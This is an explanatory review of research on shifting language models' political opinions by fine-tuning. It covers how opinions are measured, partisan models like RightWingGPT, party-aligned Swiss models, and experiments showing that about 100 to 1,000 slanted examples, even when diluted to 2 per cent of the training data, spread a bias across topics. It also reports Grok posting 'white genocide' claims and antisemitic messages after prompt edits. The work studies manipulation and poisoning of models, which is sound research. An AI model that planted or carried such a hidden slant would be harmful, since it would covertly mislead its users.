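# Changing a language model's political opinions by fine-tuning: how little it takes and how far the change spreads

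## What a model's political opinions are and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. When a user asks one of them whether the government should raise the minimum wage or admit fewer immigrants, it often takes a side, and its positions are fairly consistent across many such questions. Researchers have found that they can change these answers with a modest amount of extra training. This is called ideological fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples chosen to move its political positions in one direction. Two questions recur in the research: how little training is enough, and how far the change spreads beyond the topics in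 the examples.

Changing a model's political opinions means changing its opinion profile, the pattern of positions it expresses across many contested political questions. The term describes the model's output and does not imply that the model believes anything. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) take the same position in a footnote to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, where they use "LM opinions" as shorthand and regard the models as reflecting the opinions of the people involved in their design.

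A single answer is weak evidence of a model's political profile, because the model may answer differently when the question is reworded, or even when the same question is repeated. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, therefore define a model's stance by how consistently it supports or opposes a policy. They took 239 statements from voter questionnaires in seven European countries, worded each one six ways, paired each wording with twelve instructions, and sampled 30 answers for each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A stance near +1 or −1 means that the model almost always takes the same side, while a stance near zero means that it switches between support and opposition.

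### How a chat model comes by its answers

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm uses an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, to adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the model gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently. Rozado (2025) points out in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that base models tend not to follow instructions, so developers rarely deploy them for public use.

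Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. It usually starts with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to example requests. People or other AI systems then compare possible answers, and preference training makes the preferred kind more likely.

The later stages use far less text than the first. For OLMo 3, a model whose makers publish the training data, Ceron and colleagues list about 4 terabytes for the main pretraining stage and 180 gigabytes for a second round on better-filtered text. Post-training uses 3 gigabytes of supervised examples and 810 megabytes of preference data, less than a thousandth as much text as pretraining, but its political content is more lopsided. Ceron and colleagues count 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the main pretraining set and 6.3 in the supervised examples.

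The base model already leans the same way as the finished model on the eight policy areas tested, but more weakly. Some of that weakness may be noise, since base models often fail to answer the question. The model's positions also correlate strongly with those in the data at every stage of OLMo 3's training (0.91 or higher). The researchers stress that these correlations do not show that changing the data would change the model by a matching amount. Fine-tuning experiments test that directly.

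### Ways to retrain a finished model

The most common way to change a model's political opinions is supervised fine-tuning, which repeats the first step of post-training with new data. The training set consists of instruction-response pairs, such as the question "Should the state tax high incomes more heavily?" and a short answer arguing that such taxes discourage work. For each word of the answer, the algorithm computes the probability the model assigned to it and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. After training on enough pairs that argue from the same side, the model produces similar arguments in response to new questions.

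Preference optimisation needs two answers to each question, one chosen and one rejected. To push a model to the right, an experimenter would mark the conservative answer as chosen and the progressive one as rejected. The older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer and then rewards the chat model for producing them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. Let Δ⁺ be the rise in the log-probability of the chosen answer since training began, and Δ⁻ the same rise for the rejected answer. DPO minimises −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls as Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ grows.

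Either method can update all of a model's weights, but this takes expensive hardware when the model has billions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids most of that expense. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA and training changes only B and A. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it (B and A together) has 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) retrained four open models of 4 to 8 billion weights with parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA. They changed only the attention matrices, the part of the network that relates each word to the words around it.

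Continued pretraining trains a model further on ordinary text, such as several years of articles from one side's newspapers. As in its original training, the model predicts the next word or, in some older models, a hidden word in the middle of a sentence. The text contains no questions paired with example answers, so any effect on the model's replies to political questions is indirect.

### The usual instruments

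To show that any of these methods changed a model's opinions, an experimenter has to measure them before and after. The most popular test is the Political Compass Test, a public online questionnaire from 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong", each with four possible responses from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The website converts the responses into two scores, one from −10 (economic left) to +10 (economic right) and the other from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

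The site's owners do not publish the formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered it almost perfectly by submitting 372 random sets of responses and fitting a linear model to the coordinates the site returned. They found that 18 statements affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Switching from one extreme response to the other on an economic statement moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social statement moves the social coordinate by 0.47.

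In their reconstruction, uniformly random responses average zero on both axes, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one (calculated from the variances they report). So a model that scores near the centre may be giving moderate answers, or answers that have little to do with the statements.

Opinion polls allow a richer comparison because real people have answered the same questions. Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the responses of the American public and of 60 groups within it. For each question, they took the probability the model gave to each answer letter, rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, and compared the result with the distribution of human answers. They measured the difference using the Wasserstein distance, which counts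 how much probability would have to move, and over how many steps of the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. To score agreement on a question with N answer options, they divided this distance by N − 1 and subtracted the result from 1.

Suppose everyone in a group picks the first of four options. A model that puts all its probability on the second option is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 0.67. A model that puts all its probability on the fourth option scores 0. Simply counting matching answers would give both models 0.

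This kind of agreement shows which people a model's answers resemble, but it doesn't place the model on a left-right scale. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) use it to measure political lean. They compute the model's distance from Democratic-leaning and from Republican-leaning respondents, then calculate the share of questions on which the model is closer to the Democrats.

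The remaining method lets the model answer in its own words, since users of chat models seldom ask for a letter from A to D. This can produce thousands of answers, so the experimenter usually relies on a model judge, a second language model that labels each answer as left, right or neutral. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge answers to questions about six topics, including guns and science.

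To check GPT-4's labels, Chen and colleagues had three people annotate a sample. Agreement between GPT-4 and each person, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.70 and 0.73, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. This is respectable for a subjective task. GPT-4 was much less reliable on the neutral label than on the other two. On a score that combines missed and false labels, with a maximum of 1, it reached 0.92 for left and 0.85 for right against one annotator, but only 0.42 for neutral. A reported rise in neutral answers therefore deserves more caution than a reported swing from left to right. Chen and colleagues also instructed the models to give an answer that "reflects a distinct political ideology", with neutral as a permitted option, which probably produces more partisan answers than an everyday question would.

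### The lean score and the shift

Chen and colleagues compute a lean score from such labels by counting each left answer as −1, each neutral one as 0 and each right one as +1, then taking the average. If a model gives 70 left, 20 neutral and 10 right answers, its lean score is (−70 + 0 + 10) / 100 = −0.6. The score ranges from −1, when every answer is left, to +1, when every answer is right.

A model's average score can be close to neutral even when nearly all its answers take a side. Before any retraining, Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, gave 50.0 per cent left, 1.9 per cent neutral and 48.1 per cent right answers on immigration. The left and right answers almost cancelled out, so its lean score on that topic was −0.02.

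The shift is the lean score after training minus the lean score before it, on the same questions. Suppose the model in the example gives 15 left, 20 neutral and 65 right answers after fine-tuning. Its score is now +0.5, so the shift is 0.5 − (−0.6) = +1.1, a large move to the right. The shift can range from −2 (all right to all left) to +2 (all left to all right).

Few models have that much room in both directions. A model that starts at −0.6 can move at most 0.4 further left but as much as 1.6 to the right. A larger rightward shift therefore doesn't prove that models take up conservative material more readily, and any comparison of the two directions has to account for the starting score. Careful experimenters also run a control fine-tune, using the same training procedure on neutral or balanced data, to measure how far training alone moves the score.

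Studies differ in which political side they give negative scores. Chen and colleagues use negative scores for the left, whereas *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests models in political role-play over several turns, uses a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal).

### Where unmodified models start

Most language models' political opinions are left of centre. In April 2026 Törnberg and Schimmel tested six chat models from five developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. All six scored left of centre on the Political Compass Test, with averages from −0.42 to −1.23 on a scale of −2 to +2 (the test's website uses −10 to +10). On 1,540 Pew questions, 57 to 63 per cent of the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. The share was 75 to 82 per cent on the 293 questions that most divide the parties.

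Open-ended tests mostly show the same leftward lean. On *PoliticsBench*, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 points on the liberal side. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged slightly on the conservative side, but not by a statistically significant amount. In January 2025, Rozado had found the same lean in conversational models using four methods, including analyses of the wording and policy content of free text.

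A model's measured opinions also depend on its size, and many fine-tuning experiments use small open models. Debevc and colleagues ran the Political Compass Test on the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages and hundreds of prompt variants. The larger models scored in the libertarian-left quadrant. On economic statements, 71 per cent of responses from the largest Gemma (27 billion weights) were left-leaning, compared with 50 per cent from the smallest (1 billion), which is what guessing would give.

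A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel used a set of 500 partisan questions, and between 70 and 77 per cent of the answers were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. When they began each question with a line in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. Some researchers, including Kamal and colleagues, doubt that such tests are a valid measure of a model's opinions.

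A model's measured position before fine-tuning can also depend on the test used. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave a Swiss voter questionnaire to 66 models, and all of them clustered on the centre-left. He then asked flagship models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, using the government's short summaries. The eight models in his comparison were 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte than to the Social Democrats on the referendums. Barmettler acknowledges that part of this gap comes from switching from a four-point scale to a yes-or-no vote, but a model's place on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referendums. A shift measured on one test may not appear on another, and a before-and-after comparison needs the same questions in the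 same wording both times.

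## Models made partisan on purpose

Most chat models start left of centre, so one of the earliest attempts to change a model's politics pushed it to the right. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, David Rozado of Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand announced RightWingGPT. It was a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's Davinci, a model in the GPT-3 family that shared a recent ancestor with ChatGPT. Later projects used newer models and had other aims, including easing polarisation and representing political parties accurately.

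### RightWingGPT

Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), a post on an economics blog, quotes Rozado's list of the conservative views he wanted his model to express: support for the traditional family, low taxes and free markets, a strong military that intervenes abroad, patriotism, and a willingness to give up some civil liberties for protection from crime and terrorism. He chose this combination to mirror the position he had measured for ChatGPT on a two-axis political map. Folding the map along the line y = −x makes the two models roughly overlap. For example, a left-libertarian score of (−4, −5) lands on a right-authoritarian score of (5, 4).

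More of Rozado's account survives in a forum thread, Scanalyst's *The Crazy Years*. He started with 354 answers to political orientation test questions and 489 longer answers. He curated them by hand, taking some from views common among Republican voters and others from writers such as Thomas Sowell, Milton Friedman and Roger Scruton. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, then reworded the questions and answers, expanding the 843 originals to 5,282 instruction-response pairs.

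The computing for trials, training and testing cost less than $300, not counting Rozado's own time, which was probably the larger expense. He could not afford to run the model for the public, according to Scanalyst, so he offered access only to interested researchers.

In a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, Rozado reported that RightWingGPT consistently gave right-leaning answers to political questions. But hundreds of the original training answers were to questions from political orientation tests, the same kind he used to score the finished model, so some of its right-wing score may come from memorised answers.

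### LeftWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT

Rozado then repeated the exercise with much more text on gpt-3.5-turbo, a newer OpenAI model. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), published in PLOS ONE, describes the three resulting models, each trained toward a different target: LeftWingGPT, a second RightWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT. Rozado trained each one through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, with two passes over the data. Each training set combined published writing with answers that gpt-3.5-turbo had generated for the purpose.

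| Model | Published sources | Text snippets | Tokens (words or word fragments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | Magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*; books by writers such as Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | Magazines such as *National Review* and *The American Conservative*; books by writers such as Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | Material from the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank; Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

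Training LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT cost about $2,000 in total, according to press coverage in the University of Notre Dame's *How Chatbots became Political*. This is several times what the 2023 model cost, but an individual could still afford it.

Rozado scored the models with eleven political orientation tests. He put each question to the model in a fresh conversation, surrounded it with randomly chosen neutral wording, and used gpt-3.5-turbo to match the reply to one of the test's permitted answers. In a sample of 119 replies from unmodified chat models, its matches agreed with his own for 93 per cent. He also used gpt-3.5-turbo to generate part of the training data and as the starting point for fine-tuning. Its use in scoring worries me less than it might, because it only had to decide which answer a reply gave, not whether that answer was left-wing or right-wing.

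The 24 unmodified chat models in the study averaged −3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test and −4.19 on the social axis, which puts them in the libertarian left. After fine-tuning, RightWingGPT moved into right-leaning regions, LeftWingGPT moved the other way, and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the centre. Rozado charts these positions without listing the scores. He didn't train a model on neutral text as a control, but DepolarizingGPT partly serves as one. It went through the same procedure without moving to either extreme, so the content of the partisan text, rather than fine-tuning itself, probably sent the other two in opposite directions.

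Rozado attributes base models' scores near the center to opposing answers that cancel out, whereas DepolarizingGPT gave consistently moderate answers. The Nolan Test, one of the eleven tests, classed most of the unmodified chat models as centrist, while the other tests mostly placed them on the left. In his 2025 report, Rozado warned that political orientation tests have their own calibration biases.

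The public version of DepolarizingGPT answers every prompt from the left, from the right and from an "integrating" viewpoint. Its developers explain in The Fulcrum, an American news and opinion site, that they hoped seeing all three answers would reduce polarisation. The PLOS ONE tests measure only the models' answers, so they don't show whether reading them reduces polarisation. The integrating viewpoint follows the principles of one think tank and one book, and people on either side might not accept it as a fair middle.

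### Letting a larger model write the training data

Rozado collected much of his material from magazines and books. For *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used a larger language model, Meta's Llama3-70B, to do most of the data preparation. They began with posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. Llama3-70B rated each post from 0 (no political content) to 3 (a strong expression of the desired ideology), with 1 meaning that the post expressed the opposing ideology. For each post that passed, it wrote an instruction that the post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning instruction-response pairs.

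Social media posts often make poor answers because their arguments are loose and their styles vary. Agiza and colleagues therefore built a second kind of dataset, in which Llama3-70B wrote two opposing answers to each instruction. DPO used one as the chosen answer and the other as the rejected one. There were 2,800 right-leaning examples and 2,300 left-leaning ones.

In one right-leaning example, the prompt is a question about how the model makes sure its sources are credible. The chosen answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected answer relies on the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC. Neither answer takes a position on a policy. Such training can change which sources a model recommends as well as what it says about taxes or abortion.

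The fine-tuned models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, were much smaller, with about 8 and 7 billion weights. With LoRA, the fine-tuning could run on a single Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics card. Agiza and colleagues do not give a cost in dollars.

During training, the researchers repeatedly asked the models for their opinions of the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and about their own political ideology. GPT-4 scored each reply from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). These prompts mostly test attitudes to parties and politicians, so the researchers also used the Political Compass Test, which covers policies. The models moved towards the intended side on both measures. Training on unstructured text, without instructions, was less effective.

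The sample answers show that a model can shift politically and still argue badly. Asked about its ideology, the left-tuned Mistral called itself a libertarian who believed in the rule of law, then ended with the stray words "can't afford it". One Llama model trained on social media posts agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, but its reason was that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy. The DPO version wrote a full argument for the same position. Agiza and colleagues credit the synthetic preference data for the improvement, but they changed both the training method and the quality of the text, so their comparison can't show how much each contributed.

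They said they wanted to show how easily someone could bias a model, and to inform debate about its ethical use. Other researchers have made similar pairs. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), a paper on measuring bias, describes fine-tuning identical models towards US conservative and liberal positions.

### Five positions instead of two

In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried for finer control than moving a model left or right. They aimed to place models at five points on the American spectrum: Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Centre, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right. On energy, for instance, a Progressive-Left model's answers should favour an immediate ban on fossil fuels, while a Left-Wing model's should favour a ten-year transition.

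Paschalides and colleagues needed examples from politicians at each point on the political spectrum, and party membership alone couldn't identify them, so they used a score based on which bills members of Congress sponsor together. The calculation starts with a table of how often each member co-sponsored bills introduced by each other member. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table, breaks this table into separate dimensions. The first generally reflects how active a member is, and the second usually separates left from right. The researchers used the second as an ideology score from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and divided the politicians into five groups with a clustering algorithm.

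The training answers came from the politicians' recorded statements. A GPT-4 model rewrote each statement as a personal opinion and paired it with a neutral question. "Abolish the death penalty" became "I believe the death penalty should be abolished", paired with a question about the model's stance on the issue. After cleaning, the number of pairs ranged from 2,093 for the Centre to 6,843 for the Progressive-Left. Training also included filling gaps in party manifestos, ranking statements by how well they fit an ideology, and identifying the subjects of bills in Congress.

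Training had two stages. The first produced a broadly left, right or centrist model, and the second refined the left and right models into two narrower positions each. The starting models were Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights), Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. With LoRA and compressed weights, the whole process ran on an Nvidia T4, an older card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

This study also tested whether fine-tuning works better than an instruction in the prompt. It compared unmodified models told which position to adopt, fine-tuned models without that instruction, and fine-tuned models with it. On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, the Progressive-Left and Centre models were 2.44 points apart with prompting alone and 7.38 after fine-tuning. On another test, Political Coordinates, the gap between the two extremes grew from 4.2 to 28.5 points. Giving the fine-tuned models the instruction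 as well added little.

Fine-tuning was much less successful at separating models on the same side of the political spectrum. On the same economic axis, the Progressive-Left and Left-Wing models ended up 1.0 point apart, and the two right-wing models 1.9 points apart. Neither gap was statistically significant.

Paschalides and colleagues see clearer separation in the ranking task, but one of their main examples is evidence against it. Mistral's Progressive-Left and Left-Wing models had a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 means identical rankings, so they ranked the statements in much the same order. Paschalides and colleagues cite the correlation's very small p-value as support for a robust distinction between the two positions, but the p-value only makes a correlation of zero implausible.

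Their last test compared the models with real politicians. Each model decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills, and the researchers calculated an ideology score from its decisions. The table below shows how far that score was from the average for politicians in the target group, in standard deviations. A positive number means the model was too far right. In each cell, the first number is for the unmodified model with an instruction, and the second is for the fine-tuned model without one.

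| Target position | Phi-2 | Mistral | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-Left | −0.24 → 1.32 | −0.71 → 1.12 | −0.92 → 1.74 |
| Left-Wing | −1.51 → 1.25 | −2.67 → 0.66 | −2.33 → −0.81 |
| Centre | 0.32 → 0.43 | −0.47 → 1.29 | −1.71 → 0.33 |
| Right-Wing | 1.40 → 2.34 | 1.72 → 0.96 | 2.44 → −1.17 |
| Conservative-Right | 0.91 → 1.18 | 1.18 → −0.55 | 0.96 → −0.48 |

Paschalides and colleagues write that fine-tuning consistently beat prompting on this task, but it brought the model closer to the real politicians in only eight of the fifteen cases. In the other seven, including all three Progressive-Left models, it moved the model further away. The task also supplied the party of each bill's sponsor, so a model could have done fairly well by following party labels without assessing the policy. The study gives good evidence that fine-tuning can make models differ widely in their politics,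 but much weaker evidence that it can make a model closely match a chosen political position.

### Reproducing the views of real parties

Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, wanted a model that could accurately state each Swiss party's views when a user asked for them. ChatGPT did this badly. When asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities, it gave almost the same supportive answer on behalf of every major party, including the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP).

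The training data came from smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates who gave similar answers to a questionnaire. About 85 per cent of candidates have a profile there, and many add comments to explain their answers. Stammbach and colleagues used about 100,000 comments from the national elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023.

They trained a single Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights for all the parties. Each prompt named a party, a language and a political question. The chosen answer was a comment by a candidate from the named party, and the rejected answer was a comment by a candidate from another party. Both comments addressed the prompt's question in the same language, so the training rewarded the model for learning what distinguishes the parties.

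The training method, ORPO, combines supervised fine-tuning with a penalty that compares the chosen answer with the rejected one. An answer with probability P under the model has odds of P / (1 − P). Let r be the odds of the chosen answer divided by the odds of the rejected one. The penalty is −log σ(log r), where σ is the logistic function, and this simplifies to log(1 + 1/r). It is 0.69 when the two answers have equal odds and falls to 0.22 when the chosen answer has four times the odds of the other. Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't compare the model with its starting point.

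Stammbach and colleagues tested the result on seven political questions kept out of training and seven more used during development. Answers written for different parties now shared about half as many words as ChatGPT's did. On MAUVE, which measures how closely machine-written text resembles a set of human texts, the ORPO model scored 0.64 and Llama 3 with ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 0.38. ChatGPT scored 0.24 without examples in its prompt and 0.49 with them. Showing ChatGPT a few real comments therefore worked at least as well as supervised fine-tuning of the smaller model, but not as well as ORPO.

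A Swiss annotator with a degree in political science preferred the ORPO model's answers in about 60 per cent of comparisons. These answers tended to be more accurate than the alternatives but were often slightly less nuanced. The annotator's choices agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.55) with those of the research team, who had discussed 40 comments in detail with the mayor of a Swiss city.

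The researchers also tried DPO but dropped it after unsatisfactory early results. Agiza and colleagues had used DPO successfully on a Llama 3 model of the same size. The two projects had different data and goals, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better for changing political answers.

The Swiss model expresses the views of whichever party the prompt names, whereas RightWingGPT was trained towards a single political position. To produce balanced overviews, Stammbach and colleagues had their model state each party's view and then had GPT-4o summarise them. They explicitly reject chatbots that act as echo chambers, and argue that a provider offering a model with a political leaning should disclose the leaning or let users choose it.

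Such work is still needed with newer models. In 2024, unmodified ChatGPT's answers to the smartvote questionnaire were closest to those of candidates from the Green Liberals, a centre-left party. The average position of the 66 models that Barmettler tested in 2026 was still nearest to the Green Liberals and the centrist Die Mitte. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) continues the work on aligning models with parties. It uses 60 smartvote questions, 48 for training and 12 for testing, and adds German parties' answers from Wahl-O-Mat, a similar voting guide.

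### Retrained models in commercial use

Companies can change a chatbot's political answers by retraining its weights or by editing its system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Editing the prompt takes minutes and leaves the weights unchanged. Users who see only the answers usually can't tell which method the company used.

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had openly retrained to remove censorship rather than to move the model left or right. The original model often refused to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated the Chinese government's position on them. According to Perplexity's announcement, experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company built a training set of about 40,000 prompts around them. Perplexity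 reported that the new model answered questions on such subjects and kept its ability in mathematics and reasoning. The company also published the weights, so outsiders could run their own tests.

The best-documented changes to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were made to its instructions. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt. After Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, the company again blamed a change outside the underlying model.

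Musk has also talked about changing Grok's weights. In June 2025 he said that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain it on the result. His statement shows that he intended to retrain Grok, but not that xAI did so or that retraining changed its politics. Grok's answers on *PoliticsBench* were slightly conservative on average, but the test can't separate the effects of retraining from those of the original training data or the instructions.

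## How few examples are enough

The projects described so far trained their models on about 2,000 to 100,000 examples. In 2024 Chen and colleagues found that only about 1,000 short answers on one topic changed a model's opinions on several others, and that in some cases 100 were enough. The two models they used, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, are now outdated, but the study is still useful because it varied the number of examples directly.

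### The IDEOINST experiment

The study's dataset, IDEOINST, has about 6,000 questions on six topics: guns and crime, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. Chen and colleagues began with 37 to 165 Pew survey questions per topic. They repeatedly showed GPT-4 five questions and asked for 20 more, throwing out any worded too much like an existing one, until each topic had at least 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to every question, each under 100 words and without stating its political leaning. For example, on whether buying a gun should require a licence, the left-leaning answer calls the requirement a sensible safety measure and the right-leaning answer appeals to the Second Amendment.

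The researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each topic and each side, 24 copies in all. Many questions touch two topics, so they used GPT-3.5 to remove any training question that also concerned one of the other five topics. They trained Llama-2 for three passes over its data and GPT-3.5 for two.

The table shows how training on gender affected Llama-2's political lean. The lean scores come from the label shares that Chen and colleagues report. Negative scores indicate a left lean and positive scores a right lean.

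| Topic tested | Before training | After left-leaning gender answers | After right-leaning gender answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (trained) | −0.78 | −0.96 | +0.34 |
| Economy | −0.66 | −0.94 | +0.59 |
| Race | −0.83 | −0.95 | +0.33 |
| Guns | −0.06 | −0.68 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | −0.82 | +0.22 |
| Science | 0.00 | −0.53 | +0.09 |

Training on right-leaning answers about gender moved the model's economic answers 1.25 points to the right, even though the filter had removed economic questions from the training set. GPT-3.5 moved further. After right-leaning training on guns, its scores on the other five topics went from between −0.85 and −0.29 to between +0.34 and +0.80.

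On the topic it was trained on, Llama-2 gave answers with almost the same mix of political labels as its training data. When GPT-4 classified its own supposedly right-leaning answers on gender, it labelled only 43 per cent of them as right-leaning, 49 per cent as neutral and 8 per cent as left-leaning. The model trained on those answers gave 43 per cent right-leaning, 48 per cent neutral and 9 per cent left-leaning answers. The match is about as close on the other five topics. Some of it may be due to memorisation, because the test questions for a trained topic included the training questions. The results on untrained topics don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence.

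Those results have exceptions. Right-leaning training on immigration moved Llama-2 about 0.2 to the left on guns, and right-leaning training on guns did not change its immigration score. After training on race, GPT-3.5 moved far from its left-leaning start on science, but 53 per cent of its science answers were neutral and only 41 per cent were right-leaning. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that it became strongly right-leaning on science.

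### Room to move

The largest shifts in the study are to the right, but on most topics the models started on the left and so had more room to move right.

Training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about guns moved its scores on the other five topics an average of 1.25 to the right, while training it on left-leaning answers moved them 0.27 to the left. But GPT-3.5 started closer to the left end of the scale, so the two shifts covered similar shares of the distance to the end, 75 per cent going right and 78 per cent going left.

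The comparison is cleaner for Llama-2 on guns, immigration and science, where it started almost exactly at zero and so had equal room to move left or right. Training it on left-leaning answers about a different topic moved these three scores an average of 0.65 to the left, while right-leaning answers moved them only 0.18 to the right. Mild training data doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4 labelled nearly 90 per cent of the right-leaning answers on guns, the economy and immigration as right, and counting only training on those topics lowers the average rightward shift to 0.11. With equal room to move either way, Llama-2 was therefore harder to move right than left, the opposite of what its largest shifts suggest.

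### A check with the Political Compass Test

GPT-4 wrote most of IDEOINST's questions and all of its answers, and it also judged the results, so a retrained model might only have picked up phrases that GPT-4 classifies as partisan. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave the retrained models the Political Compass Test, which uses human-written statements. They scored the replies with the test's own formula and with a different model judge, Claude 3 Sonnet.

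By the test's formula, left-leaning training moved both models towards the libertarian left and right-leaning training moved them towards the authoritarian right, whichever topic they had trained on. The shifts were less even when measured with Claude's labels. Left-leaning training moved Llama-2 between 0.52 and 0.71 to the left, but right-leaning training moved it only 0.15 to the right on average. After right-leaning training on race, it moved 0.03, equivalent to one of its 62 answers switching sides. GPT-3.5 moved between 0.63 and 0.89 to the right after right-leaning training, and between 0.35 and 0.65 to the left after left-leaning training.

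The check shows that GPT-4's judging does not explain the whole effect. It also gives nearly the same averages for Llama-2 as the three topics on which that model started near zero. The evidence that Llama-2 shifted broadly to the left is therefore strong, but its rightward shift depends heavily on the choice of questions.

### Changing the dose

Chen and colleagues varied the number of examples only for Llama-2. They trained it on 100, 500 or 1,000 gender pairs and tested it on the economy, race and immigration.

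With 100 left-leaning pairs, the economy and race scores came close to −1, and the immigration score went from −0.02 to about −0.7. All 1,000 pairs moved immigration to −0.82, so the first tenth of the data produced about 85 per cent of its shift. Training on 100 right-leaning pairs moved the economy and race scores clearly to the right, and each further batch added less. Immigration hardly moved at first, then drifted slowly to the right as the number of pairs grew.

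Even after training on 1,000 pairs, the model gave no more right-leaning answers on immigration than before (47 per cent, compared with 48 per cent). Its score moved right because the share of left-leaning answers halved, while the share of neutral answers rose from 2 to 28 per cent. GPT-4 labelled about half of the "right-leaning" gender answers neutral, so the model may have learned their mild tone along with their politics. The neutral label was also the one on which GPT-4 agreed least with human annotators.

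The comparison between the two directions is weakened by a difference in the data: of a hundred left-leaning gender pairs, GPT-4 labelled about 98 as left, but of a hundred right-leaning pairs, it labelled only about 43 as right. The amount of training also changed with the number of pairs. If the small runs used the study's standard settings, 100 pairs meant about 20 updates to the model's weights and 1,000 pairs meant about 190. More passes over the same 100 pairs might have shifted the model's opinions on immigration as well.

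Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, shifted the political opinions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with sets of 50 to 200 examples. They didn't vary the number of examples, but on a smaller open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, they varied the number of passes through the data and the size of the LoRA adapter. When they trained it on left-leaning economics answers, making eight passes instead of four raised the average leftward shift on other topics from 0.073 to 0.087, on a scale half as wide as Chen and colleagues'. Halving the adapter's rank from 64 to 32 cut the shift to 0.060. The number of examples is therefore only a rough measure of how strong the fine-tuning is.

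### Diluting the partisan examples

Real training sets seldom consist entirely of political arguments, so Chen and colleagues mixed their 1,000 partisan pairs on gender with neutral data from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 general instructions and answers. They used either 10,000 Alpaca examples or the whole collection. The model shifted substantially even with the whole collection, when the partisan pairs made up about 2 per cent of the data.

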